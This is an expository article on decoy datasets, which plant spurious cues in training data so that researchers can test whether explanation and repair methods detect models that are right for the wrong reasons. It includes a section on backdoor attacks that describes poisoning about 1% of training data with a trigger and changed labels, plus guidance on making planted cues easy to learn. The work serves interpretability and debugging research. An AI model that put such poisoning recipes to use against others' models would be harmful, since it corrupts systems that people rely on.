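# Decoy datasets: planting right-for-the-wrong-reasons bugs in trained models

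## What a decoy dataset is and what it is for

A decoy dataset is training data for a machine-learning model to which a researcher has deliberately added a misleading cue. The cue, or decoy, predicts the correct answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In the best-known example, the task is to recognise handwritten digits, and the decoy is a small grey square in a corner of each picture, with a shade that depends on the digit. A model can then identify the digit from the square and ignore the pen strokes. Because researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can use it to test whether an explanation method reveals the fault and whether a repair method removes it.

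### Why a high score can hide a false cue

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which are models that take an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and assign it one of a fixed set of labels, such as "benign" or "malignant", or "positive" or "negative". Developers collect correctly labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer) so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The developers keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set. The model's accuracy is the share of these examples it labels correctly.

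Training and test sets usually come from the same source: someone shuffles one collection of examples and splits it in two. Testing this way can expose a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned the wrong thing if the wrong thing works equally well on both sets. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe a collection in which all the dogs are outside on green grass. A model that detects grass will find the dogs in both sets, but it will miss a dog on a sofa. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that developers often choose between candidate models using data with the same flaw. This gives them no reason to prefer a model that has learned to recognise dogs over one that detects grass.

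The link between grass and dogs is a spurious correlation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the label and a feature outside F_relevant, the subset of input features that serves to solve the task in the intended way. Even a cue that matches the label in every example can be spurious, because the definition depends on the intended task and not on the strength of the correlation. Waterbirds, for instance, appear mostly in front of water. If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, the background is irrelevant and its correlation with the label is spurious. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be relevant and the correlation between the birds' bodies and the label would be spurious. Separating spurious correlations from genuine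 ones therefore requires knowing what the task is, which no calculation on the data alone can provide.

Training rewards agreement with the labels, regardless of which cue produces it. When two cues both produce agreement, models tend to rely on the one that is easier to learn.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) drew the distinction that the later work relies on. They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. An accurate model that fails the second condition is right for the wrong reasons. Their example is a hospital model for prioritising pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of readmission. This was true in the hospital's records because patients with asthma had received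 better care from the start. Using that rule to give asthmatic patients lower priority would have been dangerous.

### The coloured patches in the ISIC skin images

It is hard to establish how much a model depends on a false cue when nobody planted the cue. A well-studied case comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which publishes images of skin lesions that researchers use to train diagnostic models. About half of the images of benign lesions contain a brightly coloured patch, and none of the images of malignant lesions do. A network that answers "benign" whenever it detects a patch will be right about every image that has one. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, at one point call the patches band-aids, but Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, identify them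 as colour calibration charts.

Rieger and colleagues trained a network on the images and drew heatmaps, in which lighter regions contributed more to the network's answer. The patches showed up as light regions, which suggests that the network was right for the wrong reasons. But on images without patches, it did almost as well as a second network trained without any of the patched images. The first network had an AUC of 0.87 and the second had 0.88. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

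These two figures don't show how far the network depends on the patches. The AUC depends only on the order in which a network ranks the images. When no test image has a patch, the weight the network gives to patches affects all the images more or less alike and need not change their order. A network that would call any malignant lesion benign if a patch lay beside it could still score 0.87 on this test, provided it had also learned something about lesions. Leaving out the patched images also weakens the comparison because it removes nearly half of the benign training examples, so the two networks differ in more than their exposure to patches.

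Nauta and colleagues tested this more directly by training a network of the same design and then editing the test images. When they painted over the patches in benign images with artificial skin, the network's prediction changed from benign to malignant for 21.1% of these images. When they pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, the network's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it classifies correctly, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The network relied heavily on the patches, which the AUC comparison had not revealed.

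However, a fall in sensitivity after pasting in patches is not purely a measure of what a network has learned about patches. The same team retrained the network on images in which they had painted out the patches, so it could not learn to associate patches with benign lesions. Pasting patches into malignant images still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. The team checked whether the pasted patches were covering important skin and found that they were not. Their guess is that the patches were so unlike anything in the new training data that the network's answers became unreliable. They also suspected that patches tend to appear in images that are easy to call benign anyway, and they noticed that ruler markings, which are more common beside malignant lesions, might be another false cue in the same data. An investigator of natural data does not know how many such cues there are, and has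 no second photograph of the same lesion without the patch.

### Attribution methods, and what a planted cue supplies

The ISIC heatmaps came from an attribution method, a technique that scores each part of an input by its contribution to a prediction. For an image the parts are pixels or regions, and for a text they are words or fragments of words. Three methods recur throughout this literature:

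- Input gradients measure how strongly the model's output would move if each input value changed by a tiny amount.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's answers to them, and fits a simple model that imitates those answers near the original.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual one.

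These methods can disagree badly. Filippova and Ebert show four of them applied to a single example for a sentiment classifier. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, another gave it the lowest, and the other two put it somewhere in the middle. On an ordinary model, we can't tell which method is correct because nobody knows what the model used. The same problem arises when a heatmap leaves the ISIC patches dark, since it would look the same whether the network doesn't use the patches or the method fails to detect that it does.

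Planting the cue removes much of this doubt, because the builder knows which pixels or words carry the decoy and which label it points to. If a model relies on the decoy, an explanation of that model should give those pixels or words a high score, and the builder can count how often it does. The builder also has the same data without the decoy, so they don't have to edit the cue out and risk changing something else. A control model with the same architecture and training, but clean data, shows how the model would have behaved without the decoy.

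Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, define a decoy as a modification to the training signal that introduces spurious correlations or artefacts. The result is a decoy dataset. The technique is close to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to make a model misbehave, but the purpose is different. Other names for the same thing in the literature include shortcuts, confounders, spurious features and Clever Hans behaviour, the last after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers who use one of these vocabularies too often cite only each other. Most of these terms also cover cues that got into the data by accident, as the ISIC patches did, so it is useful to reserve "decoy" for cues that were planted deliberately.

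### From testing repairs to a call for shared models

Decoy datasets were first made to test a training method. Ross and colleagues had devised an explanation penalty, an addition to training that penalizes a model for relying on parts of the input that someone has marked as irrelevant. To test it, they needed data containing something they knew was irrelevant but also knew a model would tend to use, so they made Decoy-MNIST by adding grey squares to the MNIST digits. Rieger and colleagues later did the same for text, adding telltale words to film reviews to test their own penalty.

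In 2020, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used a decoy dataset to test attribution methods rather than to cure the network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, they created several kinds of bug, including one in which every bird in a set of photographs appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They tested whether attribution methods would highlight the background, and whether people who saw the attributions would decline to recommend the model.

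Idahl and colleagues reviewed these and similar experiments and found that all of them depended on a deliberately planted bug, but that nobody had thoroughly studied how to plant one. If the model never picked up the decoy, or if the decoy was so crude that anyone could spot it in the raw data, researchers would learn little from the experiment about how useful explanations are. Idahl and colleagues called for design rules and proposed several for text. They also called for a "benchmark collection of verified buggy models" that different groups could share. "Verified" here means that somebody has confirmed that each model really uses its decoy.

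No such collection seems to have come into common use in the five years since, although this is hard to prove. The catalogue in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* is the nearest thing to a shared resource, but it lists datasets, so each user still has to train a model and check it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) comes closer in one respect, although its models were used only in that study. Its experiments use a numerical score to confirm that a model relies on its planted signal, and a model counts as normal only if its score is below 0.1 for every class and for each of three signals.

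Meanwhile, researchers have kept making their own decoys. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) inserted shortcuts into text data to see whether their detection method would recover them. Their team included Avishek Anand, who had co-written the 2021 proposal. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) still uses Decoy-MNIST, along with a Decoy IMDB made from film reviews and a new Decoy DERM made from images of skin lesions. In 2026, Delzer and Bender poisoned each of their datasets in two ways. One likely reason is that a decoy dataset is easy to make from a recipe of a few lines, whereas a trained model ties its user to one architecture that may not suit the method under test. This makes results harder to compare. When two papers report different success rates for integrated gradients, the difference may come from the decoy, the model or the method's settings, and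 it is hard to tell which without a common set of models.

Anyone who needs a verified buggy model will therefore probably have to build it. The builder chooses a decoy that the model can easily learn, plants it in the training data, and trains the model along with a control. Before using the model to test explanations or repairs, the builder needs to check that it relies on the decoy, because training doesn't guarantee this. If the digits are easy enough, a network may use them and ignore the squares. An explanation that gave the squares no weight would then be correct, but a builder who had skipped the check would count it as a failure.

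## Why contaminating the data differs from contaminating the weights

To plant a decoy, the builder has to alter a dataset and then train a model on it. Damaging the parameters, or weights, of a finished model would be quicker, but Idahl and colleagues argue that this produces the wrong sort of fault, because it makes the model's answers wrong and anyone who measures its accuracy will notice. Their argument works for the damage they had in mind, but some changes to the weights barely affect accuracy, and defects in the data can affect it a good deal.

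### Three places where a bug can enter

Adebayo and colleagues define a model bug as contamination in learning or prediction that causes a model to give incorrect answers or to learn associations that lead to errors. They classify bugs by where the contamination enters. Normally, training looks for the weights θ that minimise a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the labels:

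`argmin_θ L(X_train, Y_train; θ)`

The trained model f then turns a new input into a prediction:

`y_test = f_θ(x_test)`

Data contamination alters the training inputs X_train or the labels Y_train. Weight contamination, which Adebayo and colleagues call model contamination, alters θ. Test-time contamination alters x_test. The team tested four bugs:

- Spurious correlation, `argmin_θ L(X_spurious artifact, Y_train; θ)`. The labels are correct, but the training inputs carry an artefact that predicts them. A decoy is a bug of this type.
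- Labelling errors, `argmin_θ L(X_train, Y_wrong label; θ)`. The inputs are sound, but some of the labels are wrong.
- Re-initialised weights, `f_θinit(x_test)`. The model makes predictions with some or all of its weights back at random values.
- Out-of-distribution inputs, `f_θ(x_OOD)`. A sound model receives inputs from a different source than its training data, such as a picture of a shoe given to a network that has only seen digits.

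Their appendix adds two more bugs that they did not test. In the frozen-layer bug, a programming mistake keeps one layer of the network fixed during training. In a pre-processing mismatch, somebody prepares the test inputs differently from the training inputs.

In both data bugs, training minimises the loss on the contaminated data, and all the layers of the network adapt to one another. Re-initialisation happens after training, so the rest of the network does not adjust to the new random values.

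### What re-initialisation does to VGG-16

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised the layers of a trained network, replacing their learned weights with random values like those a network holds before training. The network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. In a procedure called cascading randomization, they started with the top layer, which produces the final scores, and worked down one layer at a time until no learned weights remained. After each step, they drew attribution maps and compared them with the intact network's maps.

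The first step, re-initialising the top layer, is enough to ruin the predictions. The layers below it turn a photograph into a list of features, and the top layer holds a weight for every pairing of a feature with a category. In a trained network, a feature that responds to floppy ears might raise the score for "beagle". After re-initialisation, the lower layers still detect the ears, but the ears may now raise the score for "teapot". The network should then be right about as often as random guessing among 1,000 categories. Re-initialising more layers also scrambles the features.

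Adebayo and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the damaged VGG-16, saying only that such a bug will lead to "observable accuracy differences". Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, measured the effect on a small network with three hidden layers, trained on the MNIST digits. When they gave any one layer fresh random values without further training, accuracy dropped to chance.

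The VGG-16 experiment tested whether attribution maps depend on the weights at all, not whether they can find the damage. Randomizing a network's top layer changes its outputs, so a map that looks the same before and after cannot be explaining those outputs. Several methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which works backwards from the output but discards negative signals. Its maps hardly changed when the higher layers were randomized. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had reported the same result for guided backpropagation on another ImageNet classifier, whereas plain gradient maps did change.

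Re-initialising a model's weights is a reasonable way to test an explanation method, but it only checks whether the method's maps respond to the weights. A method that passes might still fail to show a person which cue the model used.

### Visible and hidden symptoms

Idahl and colleagues want to know whether explanations help people find bugs they would otherwise miss. They argue that the weight bugs of Adebayo and colleagues are not useful for testing this, because they make the model's predictions wrong, and monitoring the loss and standard performance metrics is enough to detect them. A decoy dataset produces a model whose predictions are right for the wrong reasons, so those metrics don't reveal the bug.

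The birds-and-dogs experiment supports this. The network trained on the sky and bamboo backgrounds scored 97% on test images with the same backgrounds. A network of the same design, trained and tested on the original photographs, scored 94%, so a developer who had only these two numbers would prefer the network with the bug.

But the decoy is only one kind of data contamination. Adebayo and colleagues also trained the network on birds and dogs after flipping 10% of the training labels, so that some birds were labeled as dogs and some dogs as birds. This network scored 88% on the test set, six points below the clean one. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, since the same network scored 91.7% on the validation set, a second set of held-out images, and each set contains only about 700 images. Still, a defect in the data showed up in the accuracy, which the contrast between weights and data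 would lead us not to expect.

The training accuracy gives some idea of how the damage occurs. A network that classified every training image correctly would have matched only 90% of the altered labels. This network's training accuracy was 93.2% according to the main text and 94.2% according to the appendix. If the team measured it against the altered labels, the network must have memorised some of the wrong ones. Memorising that one photograph of a sparrow is a "dog" doesn't help the network classify new photographs, and it can mislead the network about similar birds.

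This is also why test accuracy reveals the flipped labels but not the decoy. Random flips follow no pattern that the network could use on the test set, whereas the decoy follows a perfect pattern that, like the grass behind the dogs, is in the test set too. Systematic labelling errors could also go undetected. If labellers mistook every husky for a wolf in both the training and test sets, a network could learn to repeat the mistake, and its measured accuracy would remain high.

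An accuracy of 88% looks poor only next to the 94% of a clean model. A developer whose data came with the errors already in them would have no clean model for comparison, and might conclude that the task was hard. Even a developer who suspected bad labels would not know which ones to correct, so an explanation could still help find them. Idahl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind, in which an explanation method was judged by how many of the flipped labels it uncovered.

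Attribution maps seem poorly suited to that job. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The maps' structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods. A brief trial of influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the model's loss, looked more promising. For 50 examples, the team had to check an average of 11% of the training set. They cautioned that influence functions needed much more testing for this use.

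### Weight changes that leave the answers correct

Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that contaminating a trained network's weights often has little effect. They gave layers fresh random values, and also tried restoring a layer to the random values it had held before training. In the small MNIST network, restoring the first layer did serious harm, but restoring any one of the others did almost none. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, restoring a single upper layer also did little harm. Zhang and colleagues call such layers "ambient". Fresh random values did more harm, probably because the other layers had learned to work with the original ones. Restoring all the ambient layers at once damaged the network, so the tolerance applies to single layers or well-chosen groups.

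Residual networks are even more tolerant of damaged weights. Each block of layers has a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output, so most of the signal can bypass a damaged block. For many blocks, even replacing the weights with fresh random values did little harm. In a 152-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, resetting a single block to its initial weights raised the error rate from 8.54% to an average of 8.74%.

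The frozen-layer bug can be just as hard to detect. When Zhang and colleagues left most of that network's blocks untrained from the start, the error rate was 9.17%, a difference few developers would notice. But the effect depends on the task and the size of the network. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet, freezing raised the error rate from 34.74% to 44.36%.

Checking accuracy does not catch every weight bug in Adebayo and colleagues' catalogue, but the bugs it misses are no substitute for a decoy. We have no reason to think that a network with an untrained block in the middle has stopped using the shapes of the objects and started using a false cue. It is probably right for much the same reasons as before, so an explanation would have no false cue to reveal.

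In principle, changing the weights directly could also produce a model that is right for the wrong reasons, because whatever a network learns from a decoy dataset ends up in its weights. Someone could train one network on decoy data and copy its weights into a clean network of the same architecture, which would create exactly the bug that Idahl and colleagues want. The reason to contaminate the data is practical. Nobody can work out by hand the millions of numbers that would make a network rely on a grey square and otherwise behave normally, and training on a decoy dataset is a simple way to find them. Such training often gives a model a new and consistent wrong reason for its predictions, which random damage to the weights almost never does.

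### What 54 people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the buggy models from a sound one. Of the 54 people they recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dogs at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and an attribution map. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

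All the models were versions of ResNet-50, a residual network, trained to distinguish ten breeds. There were five conditions:

- a normal model;
- a model with a re-initialised top layer;
- a model trained on random labels;
- a decoy model, trained and shown on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees;
- the normal model applied to breeds it had never seen, so that it could not give the right answer.

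The maps came from input gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image) or integrated gradients. The normal model's median rating was 4 with input gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. In the same order, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the decoy model and 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on random labels. Participants firmly rejected the model with the re-initialised top layer, and they did not recommend the normal model when it was given unfamiliar breeds.

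One of these medians must be wrong. The appendix gives a mean of 1.31 for the random-label model with SmoothGrad. If the median were 2, at least half the ratings would be 2 or higher, and since no rating can be below 1, the mean would be at least 1.5. The medians for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients may have been swapped. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because participants rejected the model either way.

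The reasons people gave matter more than their ratings. They rejected the re-initialised model because it named the wrong breeds, and rarely because of the maps. The same was true of the random-label model and the unfamiliar breeds. This fits Idahl and colleagues' argument well, since people can find these bugs from the predictions alone. We can infer little from this about milder labelling errors, though, because the team randomised every training label for the random-label model, not 10% of them. A model that was right 88% of the time would get all four dogs on a screen right in about 60% of cases, and a tester would then see nothing wrong.

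The decoy model's predictions did not help participants judge it, and their opinions were divided. For each type of map, most participants said that it did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the model. Those who saw integrated gradients rated the decoy model 3.05 on average and the normal model 2.81, so these maps did not lead them to prefer the normal model. Participants who saw Gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave the decoy model much lower ratings, but the maps may not have been the cause. The pasted backgrounds in the decoy images may have looked odd enough to put people off, and no group rated the models without maps.

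*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* added a group that saw only the predictions in a follow-up with 200 people. This group gave the decoy model a median rating of 4, whether or not the researchers had warned them that it might use a false cue. This is the most direct evidence that predictions alone do not expose a decoy. Among people who had not been warned, each of the three explanation methods lowered the median to 3, which indicates doubt rather than rejection. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV lowered it to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a category's score responds to a concept the user chooses in advance, so it suits people who already know what to look for.

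Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the model's predictions because the task made this easy. Many people can recognise a pug and will notice when a model calls it a Saint Bernard. It is unclear whether participants would rely on predictions in a field they knew nothing about, and the follow-up doesn't settle this because it also used dog breeds. However, the caveat concerns what people notice by eye. A layperson might not spot the errors of a re-initialised network that reads X-rays, but measuring its accuracy on a correctly labelled test set would still reveal them.

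### Decoys and backdoors

A backdoor is another bug that people plant through the training data, and it too leaves ordinary accuracy intact. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who can alter a small fraction of the training set, typically around 1%. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to those examples and changes their labels to a chosen class. In their illustration, the trigger is a red square and the class is "dog". The trained model classifies a photograph of a horse correctly, but classifies the same photograph as a dog when it includes the square. The attack succeeds if the trigger reliably changes the model's answers and the model performs about as well as before on clean inputs.

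A coloured square can serve as either a decoy or a backdoor trigger, and accuracy on ordinary inputs reveals neither. A decoy is present in those inputs and points to the right answer, so a model that relies on it scores well. A trigger is absent from them, so the model uses the intended features. When the trigger does appear, it forces a wrong answer. A good explanation of a decoy model's correct answers on ordinary inputs should therefore show that the model relies on the decoy, whereas explanations of a backdoored model can expose the fault only on inputs that contain the trigger.

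Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that the boundary is this firm. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The labels were still correct, so the hats amounted to a decoy in the training data. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat", as a trigger would. They also found triggers that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unmodified ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball". They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, the line between a trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial".

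Their point concerns a defender who has to find a trigger in data that somebody else prepared. The builder of a decoy dataset can still use the distinction, because they know what the cue is and how many inputs contain it. But the distinction depends on how the cue relates to ordinary inputs, not on the cue itself. Nauta and colleagues' experiment with the skin images shows how easily a cue can change from one kind to the other. The coloured patches helped the network on ordinary images of benign lesions, but when pasted beside malignant ones they acted much like a trigger.

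In the table, ordinary accuracy means accuracy on the test set a developer would normally use. For the decoy, that test set also contains the decoy.

| Bug | Ordinary accuracy | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy in the training inputs | High, sometimes higher than a clean model's (97% against 94% for birds and dogs) | Inputs in which the decoy is missing or points to another label; possibly an explanation |
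| 10% of training labels flipped at random | Lower (88% against 94%) | Comparison with a clean model; finding the individual labels takes further work |
| Backdoor | About the same as a clean model's | Inputs with the trigger added |
| Top layer re-initialised with fresh random values | Close to guessing | Accuracy, loss, or a look at the predictions |
| One residual block restored to its starting values | Often almost unchanged | Comparison of the weights with a saved copy |
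| Layers frozen during training | Slightly or clearly lower, depending on the network and the task | A check of which weights changed during training |
| Inputs from a different source | Unchanged, because the usual test set contains no such inputs | Accuracy on labelled examples from the new source |

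## Choosing the decoy

The builder of a decoy dataset has to choose the cue, how many examples contain it, and how reliably it predicts the label. Idahl and colleagues propose three measures for describing a decoy and two requirements for a good one. The measures are quick to compute, but it is harder to predict whether a network will learn the decoy, because that also depends on the architecture, the amount of data, and how easily the network can extract the cue from the input.

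### Applicability, productivity and coverage

Idahl and colleagues adapted their measures from Niven and Kao's work on telltale words in a test of argument comprehension. The measures describe a decoy word or phrase d. X is the set of all examples, and X_d is the set of examples that contain d.

- Applicability is the number of examples that contain the decoy: `a_d = |X_d|`.
- Productivity is the share of those examples that carry their most common label: `p_d = max_c(n_c) / a_d`, where n_c is the number of examples in X_d with label c.
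- Coverage is the share of all examples that contain the decoy: `c_d = a_d / |X|`.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 film reviews contain the word "movie", and that 22 of these are positive and 18 negative. The word has an applicability of 40, a coverage of 4% and a productivity of 22/40, or 0.55, so it barely predicts whether a review is positive. Deleting the 18 negative reviews, without editing the text of any others, lowers applicability to 22 and coverage to 22/982, or 2.2%. But it raises productivity to 1, because every remaining review that contains "movie" is positive.

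Idahl and colleagues report the "applicability" of their "movie" decoy as below 3.3%, but they define applicability as a count, so the percentage must be the coverage.

Productivity means little unless it is compared with the label's share of the whole dataset. With two labels it cannot fall below 0.5, which is why 0.55 is so weak. But if 90% of all the reviews were positive, even a word with no connection to the verdict would have a productivity of about 0.9.

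Coverage and productivity are also meant for a cue that points to one label. In Decoy-MNIST every training image has a grey square whose shade depends on the digit, so counting all the squares as one decoy would give a coverage of 1 and a productivity of about 0.1. It makes more sense to treat each shade as a separate decoy, with a coverage of about 0.1 and a productivity of 1.

### Adoptable and natural decoys

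Idahl and colleagues call a decoy adoptable if a model will pick it up in training. They argue that the decoy rule should be more superficial than the intended rule or have much higher productivity, since a model may otherwise learn the intended rule. The decoy's coverage also has to be reasonably high. The builder can only guess at some of this, because nobody knows exactly how complex the intended rule is.

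The architecture must also be able to detect the cue. A bag-of-words model counts the words in a text but ignores their order, so it cannot learn a decoy that depends on a word's position. Similarly, a network that receives greyscale images cannot learn a decoy that depends on colour.

A natural decoy is one that could occur in real data and that people will not easily spot in the raw examples. Results from a decoy that could never occur may not carry over to real bugs. Inserting the word "text" at a random place in every positive sentence meets neither condition, because it produces ungrammatical sentences and anyone who reads a few will notice.

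These requirements conflict. A builder who inserts a word can put it in every positive example, which makes it very easy to learn. Deleting examples leaves the remaining sentences unaltered, but coverage then depends on how common the word already was. A more common word gives better coverage but can require more deletions, which skew the balance of classes. In a set of 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, a word might occur in 300 positive and 300 negative reviews. Making it a perfect decoy means deleting the 300 negative reviews that contain it, which leaves a set that is 71% positive.

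That imbalance can itself become a cue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar effect in the Waterbirds photographs, where the landbird majority acted as a second shortcut. A builder who wants a model with a single known fault should restore the balance, for instance by also deleting some positive reviews that lack the word.

The conflict is less severe when a network can detect something that people overlook. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes several false cues in medical images. Some are objects that belong in the picture, such as chest drains. Hospitals often take chest X-rays after treating a collapsed lung, so a drain predicts the diagnosis, and a network that relies on it does worse on untreated patients. Other cues are hard to see,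 such as slight structural differences in a set of synthetic brain scans. These subtle cues are natural in Idahl and colleagues' sense, but they suit automatic scoring better than a study with human participants, who might not recognise the cue even if a heatmap highlighted it.

### When two rules both work

A network may rely on the decoy or on the intended features, and we can't always predict which from the three measures. Ross and colleagues made a small dataset that isolates the problem. Each image is five by five pixels, in up to four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. A network could classify every image correctly using either the corners or the top row.

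Ross and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers several times, from different random starting weights, and it consistently learned the corner rule. It could also learn the top-row rule, and did so when they penalised it for relying on the corners. At intermediate penalty settings, it used a mixture of both.

They suggest in an appendix that the top-row rule may be harder to learn from examples, because three pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, whereas four corners can match in only 4, one for each colour. Their results fit this, since networks that had to avoid the corners were less accurate until they had enough training data.

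Comparing the pixels in pairs suggests a further reason. If the colours are otherwise random, a given pair of corners matches in every class 1 image and in about 24% of class 2 images. A given pair of the top-row pixels matches in no class 1 images and in 40% of class 2 images. The corner rule therefore produces a bigger difference between the classes, in six pairs of pixels instead of three.

Relations between pairs of input values matter because networks seem to learn statistics in a certain order. *Position* (2026) reviews work by Refinetti and colleagues, who found that networks first learn how the classes differ on average, then how input values vary together, and only later more complicated patterns. On this account, a square whose shade depends on the label should be among the first things a network learns, because it changes the average image of each class. But *Position* also warns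 that networks may actually be biased toward patterns that occur often, and that these may simply tend to be the patterns we can describe with simple statistics.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues tested it with images made of two halves. Class 1 joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and class 2 joined a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph with one from the other class did not change their answers. Using larger networks, adding regularisation and combining several networks made no difference.

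This result may be less absolute than it looks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the same task and reports that treating a network's top-ranked components as its most important features makes it possible to find networks that do attend to the photographs.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general and rigorous definition, so earlier researchers demonstrated simplicity bias on partly artificial images in which the features are obvious. This limits what we can conclude about ordinary photographs, but it is less of a problem for decoy datasets, whose images or texts are also partly artificial.

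### What makes a cue easy to learn

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, define two quantities that guide the choice of a decoy more precisely than "simple" does. Predictivity is how often a feature agrees with the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The researchers generated data with two features and made one more available by scaling up its values. When both features agreed with the label 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. With enough scaling, networks preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias toward the more available feature, and linear models showed relatively little.

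For a very wide network with two layers, they also derived how the two quantities trade off. If ζ_i is the network's sensitivity to feature i, a_i its availability and μ_i a number that rises with its predictivity, then

`|ζ_1| − |ζ_2| = K · (a_1²μ_1² − a_2²μ_2²)`

where K is positive. The network therefore leans towards the feature with the larger product a·μ. In their notation a predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature should win once it is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation involves several approximations, and I would not expect a real network to switch at exactly this point.

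In images, a feature's availability depends partly on its size and colour. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and trained an 18-layer residual network on the images. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network favoured it even when it was the less predictive of the two. In the Waterbirds photographs, shrinking the visible background or removing its colour made networks better at recognising birds on a misleading background. A builder can therefore strengthen a decoy by enlarging or colouring it, though this makes it look somewhat less natural.

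Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse a simpler model, linear regression, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the input values. They split each input into a core part x, which determines the label g, and a spurious part y, which is merely correlated with x. To measure what a trained model f has learned about y, they swap x for an unrelated core part x̃ and calculate whether the output still varies with the original label:

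`C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g)`

If a random object replaces the boat in a photograph, the blue background stays the same, and the output still leans towards "boat", then C is positive.

Bombari and Mondelli then derive an upper limit on C that rises with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of y, their measure of simplicity. This eigenvalue is high when the spurious pixels vary together in a few consistent ways. The limit falls as y becomes less predictable from x. For example, if the spurious part y is a colour, the core part x is one of two digits, and their correlation is α, the variation left in the colour once the digit is known is 1 − α². In an experiment on photographs of boats and trucks, C fell when they evened out the variation in the backgrounds, which is consistent with the analysis.

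Their analysis also shows that, without regularisation (here a penalty on large weights), linear regression learns no spurious correlation on average. With a moderate penalty, it does learn one. Under their assumptions, the penalty that gives the best test loss lies in the range where C is still rising, so a builder who tunes a model on data that contain the decoy will tend to select settings that favour reliance on it. Two-layer neural networks learned the correlation even with almost no penalty.

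### How few examples can be enough

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few training images can carry a decoy for a network to still learn it. They added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 training images of one class in MNIST and in Fashion, a set of clothing pictures. Both datasets have 60,000 training images. In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, they added the pattern to at most 1,000. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of the chosen class rose by more than ten percentage points.

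The strongest pattern was random noise across the whole image. One to three training examples containing it were enough to raise this count significantly. Small, localised patterns generally had weaker effects, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding about footprint.

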